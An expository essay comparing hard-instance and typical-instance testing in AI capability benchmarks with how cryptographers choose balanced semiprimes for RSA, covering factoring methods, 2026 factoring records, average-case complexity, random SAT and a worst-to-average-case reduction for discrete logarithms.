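# Hard Instances and Typical Instances in AI Capability Evaluation, Compared with the Choice of Numbers for Factoring

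## Worst cases, typical cases and what a score measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, marks the responses, and usually reports the percentage that were correct. Whoever chooses the questions very often chooses hard ones. Cryptographers do something that looks similar when they judge methods of factoring, which means splitting a whole number into the primes that multiply to give it. They test the methods on numbers they expect to be hard to factor. They have good reasons for this, but it is much less obvious that those reasons apply to a language model's percentage score on an exam.

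The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide distinguishes capability evaluations from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model that can write a working computer virus but nearly always declines has the capability but lacks the propensity. The guide also recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing before they choose a test, because the purpose affects every later decision, including which questions to use.

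### Items and distributions

An item, or instance, is one question, task or number that a system has to solve. A language model may get the same item right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so each item has a chance of success between 0 and 1. For a factoring program, the natural measure is usually running time.

A distribution over items assigns each possible item a probability of turning up. The questions that reach a company's help desk in a month follow one distribution. A test set of 200 equally weighted questions is another. In the theory of computation, *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) defines a "distributional problem" as a computational problem paired with a distribution over its inputs. Changing the distribution therefore changes the problem, even if every question could have appeared under the old one.

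Worst-case performance is how a system does on the hardest item of a given size or kind. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, writes it as the minimum (or, for running times, the maximum) of performance over all inputs of a given size. For example, when sorting a list of length n, insertion sort needs a number of steps roughly proportional to n if the list is already in order, but roughly proportional to n² in general. Merge sort needs about n log n steps whatever the order. Merge sort is therefore better by the worst-case standard, although insertion sort is faster on nearly sorted lists.

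With a good worst-case result, the user does not need to know which inputs will come up. But worst-case analysis is pessimistic. Roughgarden says it assumes a "Murphy's Law" model of data, in which an adversary who knows the algorithm picks the input. He finds this "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside security, though in security such an adversary may really exist. The worst case is also harder to establish for AI models. A mathematician can sometimes prove a bound for every list of length n, but an evaluator can only try a finite number of questions. The worst case is at least as bad as the lowest success rate among those questions, and it may be worse.

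Typical performance is expected success on items drawn as they occur in a stated use. It can be much better than worst-case performance. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. A computer can settle almost all pairs quickly, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast (to run in polynomial time) on every pair.

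The word "stated" in the definition matters because "almost all pairs" means almost all under some mathematical rule for drawing them, and a chemist comparing molecules does not draw pairs by that rule. The complexity theorist Impagliazzo (1995) complains more generally, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, that the distributions that arise in practice are often difficult to characterize, so results on mathematically convenient ones fail to capture real-life difficulty. A claim about typical performance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use it applies to.

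A hard distribution is a way of drawing random items so that nearly every draw is hard for known methods. Impagliazzo points out that cryptography needs a way to generate instances that are almost all hard, and that the mere existence of hard instances is not enough. A program that makes encryption keys has to produce a fresh one for each user, so hard numbers that the program never finds don't help those users. A hard distribution still produces an occasional easy draw, and a result on it is still an average.

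### One system, many scores

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the ordinary test score in a form that makes its dependence on the items plain. (A benchmark is a fixed test set that many people use to compare models.) Let s(z) be a model's expected success on items of difficulty z, and let the benchmark hold n items with difficulties z₁ to zₙ. Then the score is

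S = [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)] / n.

The function s is a property of the model, but whoever built the test chose the list of difficulties. For a particular use, Sun and colleagues replace that list with a "target distribution" and average the same s over it, weighting each difficulty by how much it counts in that use. The two results can be very different even though the model is the same.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that in some application, 80% of the items are easy for a given model, 15% are medium and 5% are hard, and that its success rates are those in the table.

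| Class of item | Share of the use | Chance of success | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.784 |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| All items | 1.00 | | 0.879 |

Typical performance is therefore about 0.88. An evaluator who tests only on the hard items reports 0.10, and one who takes equal numbers from each class reports 0.56. The success rate on the worst single item may be 0, since the hard class would average 0.10 if the model always solved one hard item in ten and never solved the rest. An easy item could also have a success rate of 0, because a model that succeeds on 98% of easy items could be failing the same one in fifty every time.

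All of these figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. A manager deciding whether to give the work to the model needs the 0.88, because it gives the expected number of mistakes, about 121 per thousand items. A researcher who wants to know whether the next model does better on problems that this one mostly fails needs the 0.10. The 0.88 would be nearly useless to that researcher, since solving every hard item would raise it by less than five points. Someone who needs to guard against an opponent choosing the item, or for whom a single failure is a disaster, needs the 0. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes roughly this division when it pairs mean accuracy with typical-case performance and worst-case statistics with risk assessment.

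Of those 121 mistakes, 16 are on easy items, 60 on medium items and 45 on hard items. Hard items are a twentieth of the work but account for over a third of the mistakes, which is a fair argument for looking at them closely. However, a test made only of hard items would miss the mistakes on medium items, which are about half of the total.

An average success rate also hides rare failures, unlike an average running time, which one slow input can dominate. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe an algorithm that is fast on every input of length n except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ steps. If the algorithm is made quadratically slower, that one input out of 2ⁿ makes the average running time exponential. A rare failure has little effect on a success rate because the lowest score an item can contribute is 0. An item that turns up once in a million tries changes typical performance by at most one part in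 a million, however much harm the failure does.

### When the choice of items changes the ranking

People mostly use scores to compare models, and a hard test can rank models in the wrong order for typical use. Suppose a second invented model succeeds on 90% of easy items, 60% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. It scores higher than the model in the table on hard items, 0.40 to 0.10, but lower overall, 0.83 to 0.88, because it makes five times as many mistakes on the easy items that make up most of the use.

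Sun and colleagues call this problem measure mismatch and prove a limit on it. The gap between two models on the benchmark can differ from their gap in the target use by at most L × W. W is the distance between the two distributions, which is roughly how much weight must move along the difficulty scale, and how far, to turn the benchmark's mix of items into the target's. L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the models changes with difficulty. If the gap in the target use is larger than L × W, the benchmark always ranks the two models correctly. Two models whose relative strength hardly depends on difficulty are therefore safe to compare on almost any test. The benchmark can rank models incorrectly when, as in the pair above, one is steadier and the other can solve harder items.

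They also measured 25 popular benchmarks, estimating each item's difficulty from how models of varying ability did on it. For 10 of the 25, the items would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be spread evenly along it. The largest average shift was 0.178, for a set of science questions called ScienceQA, and the smallest was 0.036. An even spread is a neutral default for an evaluator with no particular use in mind, but hardly any real use has one. The study therefore shows that benchmarks weight difficulty unevenly, but it does not show how far each is from the work a given reader cares about. The scale also runs from 0 to 1 within each benchmark separately, so an item at 0.9 on one may be easier than an item at 0.5 on another.

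Readers can also misjudge how far a score applies beyond the test's own questions. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain. When the agency tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy is not typical performance, because questions similar to those in a hard test are also hard. Adding a thousand more of them would narrow the error bars around 0.10 but would not move the estimate toward 0.88.

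Two tasks can also have the same average score but different patterns of results. The models that NIST tested scored roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions, so someone looking for the worst item would probably do better to search there.

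### Two traditions of testing on hard items

Cryptographers design systems to withstand an attacker. Under the usual definitions of security, as Bogdanov and Trevisan explain, any efficient attempt to break a system may succeed only with very small probability. The encryption method RSA relies on factoring being hard, because anyone who can factor the large public number in a key can read the messages that the key protects. The relevant test of a factoring method is therefore how it does on balanced semiprimes, each the product of two random primes of about the same length that are not too close together. Its performance on ordinary whole numbers is irrelevant, since half of them are even and so have 2 as a factor. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring the balanced semiprime of that name, a 270-digit challenge number, with the AI model Claude in September 2026. The number's two prime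 factors have 135 digits each. Researchers usually report such results as the size of the number factored and the amount of computing used, and seldom as a percentage.

People who build AI test sets usually want to compare models. A benchmark no longer separates models once most of them score near the maximum, which is called saturation. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes how saturation has pushed people towards benchmark variants that focus on harder items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that designers choose questions deliberately rather than sampling at random from all the questions in a field, and end up with something like the upper part of the range of difficulty. The result is a hard set, a test set whose items somebody chose or wrote to be difficult. In some cases, the builders keep an item precisely because certain named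 models got it wrong. Difficulty also depends on who is answering. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond items and how hard the items were for the models. A test can also be too hard to compare models, because questions that every model fails do not separate them.

Both groups skip most of the items they could have used and keep difficult ones, but their purposes only partly overlap. Should evaluations of AI models use the hardest items available, and if they do, what can we conclude from the score?

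## How cryptographers choose numbers that are hard to factor

Cryptographers choose numbers for RSA by going through the known factoring methods and ruling out the numbers that each one factors quickly. This leaves balanced semiprimes, N = p × q, and each part of their definition blocks a particular attack. Cryptographers also used to require that p and q be "strong primes", but this turned out to be unnecessary.

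Sizes below are mostly in bits, or binary digits. A 2048-bit number, the usual minimum for an RSA key today, has 617 decimal digits.

"Factoring" can mean finding every prime factor of a number or finding just one. The difference matters a lot, as Bernstein (2006) points out in *Integer factorization*, because more than 70% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so finding one factor of a random number is usually trivial. (The share divisible by none of the three is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15, or about 27%.) For a product of two primes, N = pq, the two tasks are the same, because dividing N by p gives q.

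### Why both primes are large

Trial division, the simplest factoring method, divides N by 2, 3, 5 and so on until one of them leaves no remainder. It needs up to about p divisions, where p is the smallest prime factor of N.

Pollard's rho method needs only about √p steps to find a prime factor p of N. It starts from some number x, replaces x with the remainder when x² + 1 is divided by N, and repeats. The attacker doesn't know p, but each number in this sequence also has a remainder when divided by p, and there are only p possible remainders. After about √p steps, two of the numbers will therefore probably have the same remainder, for the same reason that a room of 23 people probably contains two who share a birthday. The difference between those two numbers is a multiple of p, and the greatest common divisor of that difference and N, which a computer can find quickly, is usually p itself.

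Trial division needs up to 10²⁰ divisions to find a 20-digit prime factor, but Pollard's rho needs only about 10¹⁰ steps, which is easy for a laptop. If the smallest prime factor has 1024 bits, even Pollard's rho needs about 2⁵¹² steps, or roughly 10¹⁵⁴.

Both methods are slow only when the smallest prime factor is large. If N has a fixed length and k prime factors, the smallest is at most the k-th root of N, so this limit falls as k grows. N needs at least two prime factors, since a prime can't be factored further. The best choice is therefore two primes, each close to √N, which is why such an N is called "balanced".

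### Pollard's p−1 method and "strong" primes

Some methods can find a large prime factor of N if it has a convenient form. Pollard's p−1 method relies on Fermat's little theorem. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p, and so does a^m whenever m is a multiple of p−1. For such an m, p divides a^m − 1, and taking the gcd of a^m − 1 and N reveals p.

The attacker doesn't know p−1, but can guess that all its factors are small. The attacker picks a bound B and multiplies together the largest power of each prime up to B. The product m is a multiple of p−1 whenever no prime power dividing p−1 exceeds B. Mathematicians call such a p−1 "smooth". For example, let N = 5959 = 59 × 101. Then 101 − 1 = 100 = 2² × 5², while 59 − 1 = 58 = 2 × 29. With B = 25, m is a multiple of 100 but not of 58, and the gcd of 2^m − 1 and 5959 is 101.

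Choosing p so that p−1 has a large prime factor defends against the factoring method that exploits a smooth p−1, meaning one with only small prime factors. A similar method exploits a smooth p+1, so cryptographers often required p+1 to have a large prime factor too. A prime that meets such conditions is called a strong prime. The original RSA paper recommended a version of these conditions.

In *Are 'Strong' Primes Needed for RSA?* (1999), Rivest and Silverman argue that the precaution no longer achieves anything. Rivest, who co-invented RSA, acknowledges that he had a part in the original advice. The paper's main reason is the elliptic curve method, which Hendrik Lenstra discovered in 1985.

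Pollard's method depends on p−1 because that is the size of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them. Here the elements are the non-zero remainders modulo p, and the rule is multiplication. Lenstra replaced this group with the points on an elliptic curve, roughly the solutions modulo p of an equation y² = x³ + ax + b. Depending on a and b, the number of points can fall almost anywhere between p + 1 − 2√p and p + 1 + 2√p. Pollard's method fails if p−1 isn't smooth, but an attacker using elliptic curves can keep choosing new values of a and b until the size of the group is smooth.

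The expected running time is about L(p)^√2, where p is the prime being sought and L(x) = exp(√(ln x × ln ln x)). This grows much more slowly than √p, but it still depends on the size of p.

Whoever makes the key can control p−1, but not the curves an attacker will pick at random. Rivest and Silverman compare choosing a strong prime to "locking one door, but leaving the others unlocked". Larger primes protect against both the p−1 method and the elliptic curve method.

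They also calculated how likely the attacks are to succeed against a random 512-bit prime, the size used in a 1024-bit key. Running the p−1 method with a bound of 10¹² would take 60,000 hours on a workstation of the time and would succeed with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. A single elliptic curve with the same bound has the same chance of success but takes 460,000 hours. However, an attacker can run many curves at once, and a thousand curves would raise the chance to 6 × 10⁻¹².

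Some random primes will still happen to have a smooth p−1. Are these weak keys that a careful program should reject? Rivest and Silverman propose a test. Imagine an attacker who tries a special-purpose method on one key after another until one breaks. If a fraction w of keys are vulnerable, and an attempt takes time t when it succeeds and u when it fails, the expected time to the first success is

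T = t + (1/w − 1) × u.

They count the vulnerable keys as weak only if T is less than the time a general-purpose method takes. In the example above, T is about 60,000 / (6 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 10¹⁹ hours. The general-purpose number field sieve, described below, is much faster than that, so it makes no sense to rely on p−1 being smooth.

The paper acknowledges that nobody can prove this is the right test. For example, an attacker who needs a particular key before it expires cares about the chance of success by that date. The paper considers such cases and finds none that change its conclusion.

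Standards were slower to change. NIST's *FIPS 186-3 Strong Prime Sections* (2007), a draft of an earlier US standard, required primes that met these extra conditions for 1024-bit keys, but also accepted plain random primes for 2048 bits and above. The later *FIPS 186-5* sets a minimum of 2048 bits and allows either kind of prime at every size. A mailing-list message that McLellan posted quotes Silverman as writing that the experts on factoring all thought strong primes unnecessary, but that requiring them made users more comfortable with the standard, which had some value in itself.

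### Why the primes must not be too close

Making both primes large and similar in size creates an opening for a much older method. Fermat noticed that an odd number N = p × q, with p smaller than q, is a difference of two squares:

N = a² − b², where a = (p + q)/2 and b = (q − p)/2.

Fermat's method tries values of a, starting from √N rounded up, until a² − N is a perfect square. For 5959 the square root is about 77.2, so the search starts at 78:

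| Try | a | a² − 5959 | Perfect square? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 125 | No |
| 2 | 79 | 282 | No |
| 3 | 80 | 441 | Yes, 21² |

The factors are therefore 80 − 21 = 59 and 80 + 21 = 101. Trial division by primes would have needed 17 divisions to reach 59.

The search runs from √N to (p + q)/2, so the number of steps is about

(p + q)/2 − √(pq) = (√q − √p)²/2 = (q − p)² / [2(√p + √q)²].

When p and q are fairly close, (√p + √q)² is about 4√N, and the number of steps is about (p − q)²/(8√N). For 5959 this gives 42²/(8 × 77.2), or about 2.9, which agrees with the three tries above.

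Fermat's method is very slow when the primes are far apart. The number 5961, slightly larger than 5959, is 3 × 1987. Trial division finds the 3 on its second attempt, while Fermat's method starts at 78 and doesn't succeed until it reaches 995, on its 918th try. Which of the two numbers is harder to factor depends on the method, so a number for cryptography has to be hard for every method an attacker might use.

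FIPS 186-5 requires the two primes to be similar in size but not too close together. Each prime must lie between √2 × 2^(nlen/2 − 1) and 2^(nlen/2) − 1, where nlen is the length of N in bits, and the two must differ by more than 2^(nlen/2 − 100). The range keeps the larger prime below 1.42 times the smaller. It also guarantees that N is nlen bits long, because the smallest possible product is 2^(nlen − 1).

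For a 2048-bit key the gap must exceed 2⁹²⁴. Since √N is below 2¹⁰²⁴, Fermat's method needs at least about

(2⁹²⁴)² / (8 × 2¹⁰²⁴) = 2^(1848 − 3 − 1024) = 2⁸²¹ steps.

This condition almost never rejects a pair of primes. According to a comment in the source code of the Go programming language, whose standard library can generate RSA keys, two random primes fail the check with probability 2⁻⁹⁷. The library checks anyway to comply with the standard. The primes in a typical pair are much further apart than the minimum, and Fermat's method would take about 2¹⁰¹⁵ steps to factor their product.

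So primes have to be much closer than "too close" suggests for Fermat's method to be practical. The primes of RSA-896, which Weis published in full, differ by only about 1.7%, but the gap is still about 10¹³³, and Fermat's method would have needed roughly 2 × 10¹³⁰ steps.

R. Sherman Lehman's refinement of Fermat's method works when the ratio of the primes is very near a simple fraction such as 4/3, even if the primes are far apart. FIPS 186-5 has no separate rule against such primes. Rivest and Silverman found that the refinement is about as unlikely to help against random primes as the original method. They calculated that the attack would take more than 2³⁰⁰ operations even if the two primes of a 1024-bit key agreed in their first 100 bits.

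### The number field sieve and key length

The strongest general method known for ordinary computers starts from Fermat's idea but doesn't need the primes to be close. For N = 1649, Fermat's method starts at a = 41, and its first three values of a² − N are 32, 115 and 200. None of these is a square, and Fermat's method alone would need seventeen tries. But the product of the first and third is a square, 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. Since 41 × 43 leaves remainder 114, the gcd of 114 − 80 = 34 and 1649 is a factor. That gcd is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

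Sieving methods do this on a huge scale. They collect many values that split entirely into small primes, then use linear algebra to find a selection in which every prime appears an even number of times, so that the product is a square. The general number field sieve finds its values with the help of a second number system, which keeps the numbers that have to split into small primes much smaller. Its running time is roughly

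exp[ (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ],

where (64/9)^(1/3) is about 1.923. The full formula has a correction in the exponent that disappears only slowly as N grows, so it is better for comparing two numbers of similar size than for predicting an actual time.

Neither p nor q appears in the formula for the sieve, so the sieve takes the same number of steps for every number of a given length, however carefully somebody chooses the primes. The only defence is a longer number, which is why cryptographers choose the length of RSA keys to resist the sieve. The table applies the formulas to a 2048-bit number whose primes satisfy the US standard. A step means something different in each method, so only large differences between the rows matter.

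| Method | What the cost depends on | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | Smallest prime factor | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| Fermat's method | Gap between the primes | At least 2⁸²¹ |
| Pollard's rho | Smallest prime factor | 2⁵¹² |
| Elliptic curve method | Smallest prime factor | 2¹³⁹ |
| General number field sieve | Length of N | 2¹¹⁷ |

The elliptic curve method comes closest to the sieve in speed. By the same rough formulas, the smaller prime factor of a 2048-bit number could shrink to about 750 bits before elliptic curves became the faster attack. The two primes therefore don't have to be exactly the same length at this size, but equal lengths give the largest margin against any method that looks for the smaller prime, and choosing them takes the user no extra work.

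Generating a number of this kind is easy. In one of the procedures in FIPS 186-5, a program draws a random 1024-bit number p, makes it odd, and checks that it is in the permitted range. It also checks that p−1 shares no factor with a public number in the key, because decryption wouldn't work otherwise. Then it tests whether p is prime. About one odd number in 355 of this size is prime, and the program reports a failure if it has found none after 10,240 candidates. It draws q in the same way, and draws again if q is too close to p.

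The program never tries to factor N or measure how hard N is to factor. It relies on how it drew the primes, which is enough to defeat the methods above if the draws really are random. Nobody has proved, however, that these numbers are the hardest of their length to factor.

### What happens with a random whole number

Balanced semiprimes are rare. The prime number theorem, which gives the density of primes, implies that only about one in six million 2048-bit numbers is the product of two primes in the range the standard requires.

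Knuth and Trabb Pardo (1976), in *Analysis of a Simple Factorization Algorithm*, studied trial division on a random whole number n. They worked out the probability that the kth largest prime factor of n is below n^x, for each k and each x between 0 and 1.

The median largest prime factor of the numbers up to n is about n^0.61. A prime r divides a fraction 1/r of all numbers, and no number up to n can have two prime factors above √n. So when x is at least 1/2, the share of numbers up to n with a prime factor above n^x is the sum of 1/r over the primes from n^x to n, which is approximately ln(1/x). This share is one half when x is about 0.61.

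The size of the second-largest factor is harder to estimate. In a quick argument that prompted the study, Wunderlich and Selfridge treated what is left after removing the largest factor as another random number. The largest factor accounts for about 0.61 of the digits, leaving 0.39, and 0.61 of 0.39 is about 0.24, which puts the second-largest factor at about n^0.24. The exact analysis gives a somewhat lower median of about n^0.21.

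The largest prime factor of a random 1024-bit number has a median length of about 621 bits, and the second-largest has a median length of about 217 bits. Such a number has 7.6 prime factors on average, by Knuth and Trabb Pardo's formula ln ln n + 1.03, and most of them are small.

To factor such a number completely, one only needs to find every prime factor except the largest. Dividing out the others leaves a prime, which a fast test can confirm. The elliptic curve method therefore has to find a prime of about 217 bits in the median case, against 512 bits for a balanced semiprime of the same length. Rivest and Silverman give a rule of thumb that the work grows as the fifth root of the prime found, at least for factors within practical reach. By that rule, finding the 512-bit prime takes 2^(295/5) = 2⁵⁹ times as much work. The theoretical formula L(p)^√2 gives a smaller ratio of about 2³⁷,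 or more than a hundred billion.

An attacker with a 1024-bit semiprime would use the number field sieve instead of elliptic curves, because it takes less computation on a number of that kind. It is therefore fairer to compare elliptic curves on the random number, at about 2⁵⁶ steps, with the sieve on the semiprime, at about 2⁸⁷. By that measure, the semiprime takes roughly two billion times as much work, though the same caution about comparing steps applies. Some random numbers are also far easier to factor than the median case.

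Even with trial division, the work needed to factor numbers of similar size varies widely. Trial division finishes within n^0.35 divisions about half the time, according to Knuth and Trabb Pardo. This exceeds n^0.21, the median size of the second-largest prime factor, because simple trial division must also confirm that the last factor is prime by continuing to that factor's square root. The worst case is a prime n, which requires √n divisions.

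The mean is a poor summary of how hard 1024-bit numbers are to factor by trial division, because a small minority of very hard numbers dominates it. About one in 710 of these numbers is prime and takes about 2⁵¹² divisions, so primes alone push the mean above 2⁵⁰². The median is only about 2³⁵⁸. Both are infeasible, but the mean is more than 2¹⁴⁰ times the median.

Testing factoring programs on random 1024-bit numbers would mostly measure how well they find small and medium-sized factors. A program could do well on that test and still be unable to factor any properly generated RSA key of the same length.

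### Factoring records in 2026

People track progress on factoring balanced semiprimes with a list of challenge numbers that RSA Laboratories began publishing in 1991. The names are confusing because the 260 in RSA-260 counts decimal digits, while the 896 in RSA-896 counts bits. Checking a claimed solution takes one multiplication.

The factoring record stood at the 829-bit RSA-250 from February 2020 until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days. (A GPU-day is one day of computation on a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel.) Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, said in *What's the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?* (Hall, 2026) that the larger number should take roughly three times as much computation. The formula for the number field sieve gives a ratio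 of 2.6.

RSA-896 was factored sixteen days later. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, did this on idle GPUs. The work took roughly 11,000 GPU-days, which is 2.2 times the figure for RSA-260, while the formula again predicts a ratio of about 2.6. The two projects used different software and hardware, so the agreement is only rough.

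Lu factored RSA-270 on November 12, but it has 895 bits, one fewer than RSA-896. On December 1, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks on RSA, still listed 896 bits as the public record. It attributed the year's results to faster engineering, mainly moving the number field sieve to GPUs, rather than new mathematics.

These records count only numbers without a convenient form. In September 2026 people also factored 2¹²⁷⁷ − 1, which is 381 bits longer than RSA-896, using a special version of the number field sieve that exploits a number's closeness to a power of a small number. Length is a good guide to difficulty only when the primes have been chosen to rule out such shortcuts.

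Nadia Heninger, another member of the RSA-250 team, explained in SciTechDaily that researchers regularly need these records to update recommendations on key size. A common way to express the difficulty of factoring a number is to compare it with guessing a secret key by trying every possibility. By this measure, Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit RSA key at 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ keys.

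By the same formula, a 1024-bit semiprime should be about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896 and take some 900 GPU-years on the same equipment. It may now take less. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found a less expensive way to factor keys of this size, while keys of 2048 bits and above remained secure. The formula puts a 2048-bit semiprime at about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times the difficulty of RSA-896, or roughly a trillion GPU-years, unless someone finds a better method.

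## Why hard random draws are not the same as the worst case

Nobody has proved that the numbers in RSA keys are the worst case of factoring, although people often describe them that way. Cryptography requires a hard distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, not the worst case. Whoever makes the draw must also know the solution. An RSA user, for example, works out the decryption key from the two primes.

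### Hard instances that nobody can find

In 1995, Impagliazzo explained the difference between worst-case and average-case hardness with five imaginary worlds, none of which anyone could rule out at the time. They concern NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Factoring belongs to this class because a computer can check an answer with one multiplication.

In the world Impagliazzo calls Algorithmica, computers can solve every problem in NP quickly, even in the worst case. In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but they are hard to find. Impagliazzo imagines a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss in front of the class. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss couldn't solve in a month. Encryption wouldn't work in Heuristica, because users would have to spend about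 as long making a key as an attacker would spend breaking it.

In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that defeat Gauss, but Grouse can't solve them either. Hard random draws are plentiful but never come with solutions, so a user has no advantage over an eavesdropper. People can draw hard problems together with their solutions only in the last two worlds, Minicrypt and Cryptomania. Cryptomania also has public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. RSA avoids Pessiland's difficulty by drawing p and q first and then multiplying them.

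### The Merkle–Hellman cipher

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key cipher that used the subset-sum problem, also known as the knapsack problem. The task is to find which numbers in a given list add up to a given target. Subset sum is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving every instance would lead to a fast method for every problem in NP.

Some lists are easy, however. In the list 2, 3, 7, 15, each number is larger than the sum of those before it, so anyone can find the numbers that add up to a target by repeatedly taking the largest one that fits. The owner of a Merkle–Hellman key starts with a list like this and disguises it. If the owner multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder on division by 31, the public list is 3, 20, 26, 7.

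To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, someone adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and gets 36. The owner multiplies 36 by 11 to get 396, which leaves remainder 24 on division by 31. This undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 11 = 187 leaves remainder 1 on division by 31. Since 24 = 15 + 7 + 2, the owner recovers the original bits. An eavesdropper sees only the target 36 and what looks like an ordinary list. Merkle and Hellman suggested lists of a hundred numbers, each about 200 bits long.

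Adi Shamir broke the cipher in 1982. He found a fast way to compute a multiplier and a modulus, not necessarily the owner's, that turn the public list into an easy one. The attack works because every public list in the cipher is a disguised easy list. It doesn't solve subset sum in general, which is still NP-hard.

*NP-hardness* was therefore the wrong kind of evidence. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that the worst case for the attacker is the best case for the user, and a cipher has to be secure in nearly every case. The essay quotes the complexity theorist Christos Papadimitriou, who remarked in 1995 that NP-completeness was "largely irrelevant to public-key cryptography". (A problem is NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard.) Factoring is probably not NP-hard. If it were, every problem in NP would also have short, easily checked proofs that an instance has no solution,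 which most theorists doubt.

### When random SAT problems are hard

An unsuitable distribution can also make a hard problem look easy. Satisfiability, or SAT, was the first problem proved NP-complete. An instance has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause, or show that none exist.

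Early studies reported that SAT was easy on average. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) attributes this to the distributions those studies used. For example, suppose a formula has 50 variables, and each is equally likely to appear in a clause unnegated, appear negated, or be absent. A typical clause then contains about 33 variables, and a random guess fails to satisfy it with probability (2/3)⁵⁰, about 1.6 in a billion. Even with 200 such clauses, the first guess fails for only about one in three million formulas.

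Mitchell, Selman and Levesque studied random 3-SAT, in which every clause has exactly three variables, chosen at random and each negated with probability one half. They measured how much searching a standard solving procedure had to do. Formulas with few clauses per variable were easy because they had many solutions, and formulas with many were easy because the procedure soon ran into contradictions. The hardest formulas had about 4.3 clauses per variable, the ratio at which about half of formulas have a solution. Later work on larger formulas puts the peak in difficulty near 4.26.

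The average number of solutions doesn't show where the peak is. Each clause rules out one eighth of the possible assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)^m solutions. With 100 variables and 426 clauses, that is about 250,000 solutions, although roughly half of such formulas have none. A small number of formulas with very many solutions raise the average, much as primes raise the average running time of trial division.

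Even formulas near the peak are hard only for some methods. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation, which can find solutions to random 3-SAT formulas with a million variables at about 4.2 clauses per variable. It can't show that a formula has no solution.

SAT solvers also do well on many large problems from industry. *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), a post on Computational Complexity, reports that researchers who build these solvers say "problems designed to be hard are the ones that are hard". The post notes that this differs from Heuristica, where NP problems are easy under every distribution that a computer can sample, including the one that produces RSA keys. Solving the problems that come up in practice is a weaker condition, and the post leaves open how to define it mathematically.

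In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the hypothesis is a claim about the worst case of SAT. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. This was a major theoretical result, but the algorithms may never solve a formula faster in practice. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, by the computer scientist Stefan Szeider, shows that OpenAI's version just tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

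### From random draws to every instance

For some problems, mathematicians can prove that random draws are about as hard as the worst case. The simplest example is the discrete logarithm problem. In a group whose n elements are all powers of one element g, the problem is to find the exponent x for which g^x = h, given an element h.

Suppose that someone has a program that solves this problem for 1% of the elements in a group and fails on the rest. The following steps use it to solve any instance h:

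1. Choose a random whole number r from 0 to n − 1.
2. Compute h × g^r, which equals g^(x + r). Every element of the group is equally likely to come up here, whatever h is.
3. Run the program on this new element. If it succeeds, it returns y, which is the remainder of x + r on division by n.
4. Subtract r from y, adding n if the answer is negative. This gives x, and computing g^x confirms it. If the program fails, go back to step 1.

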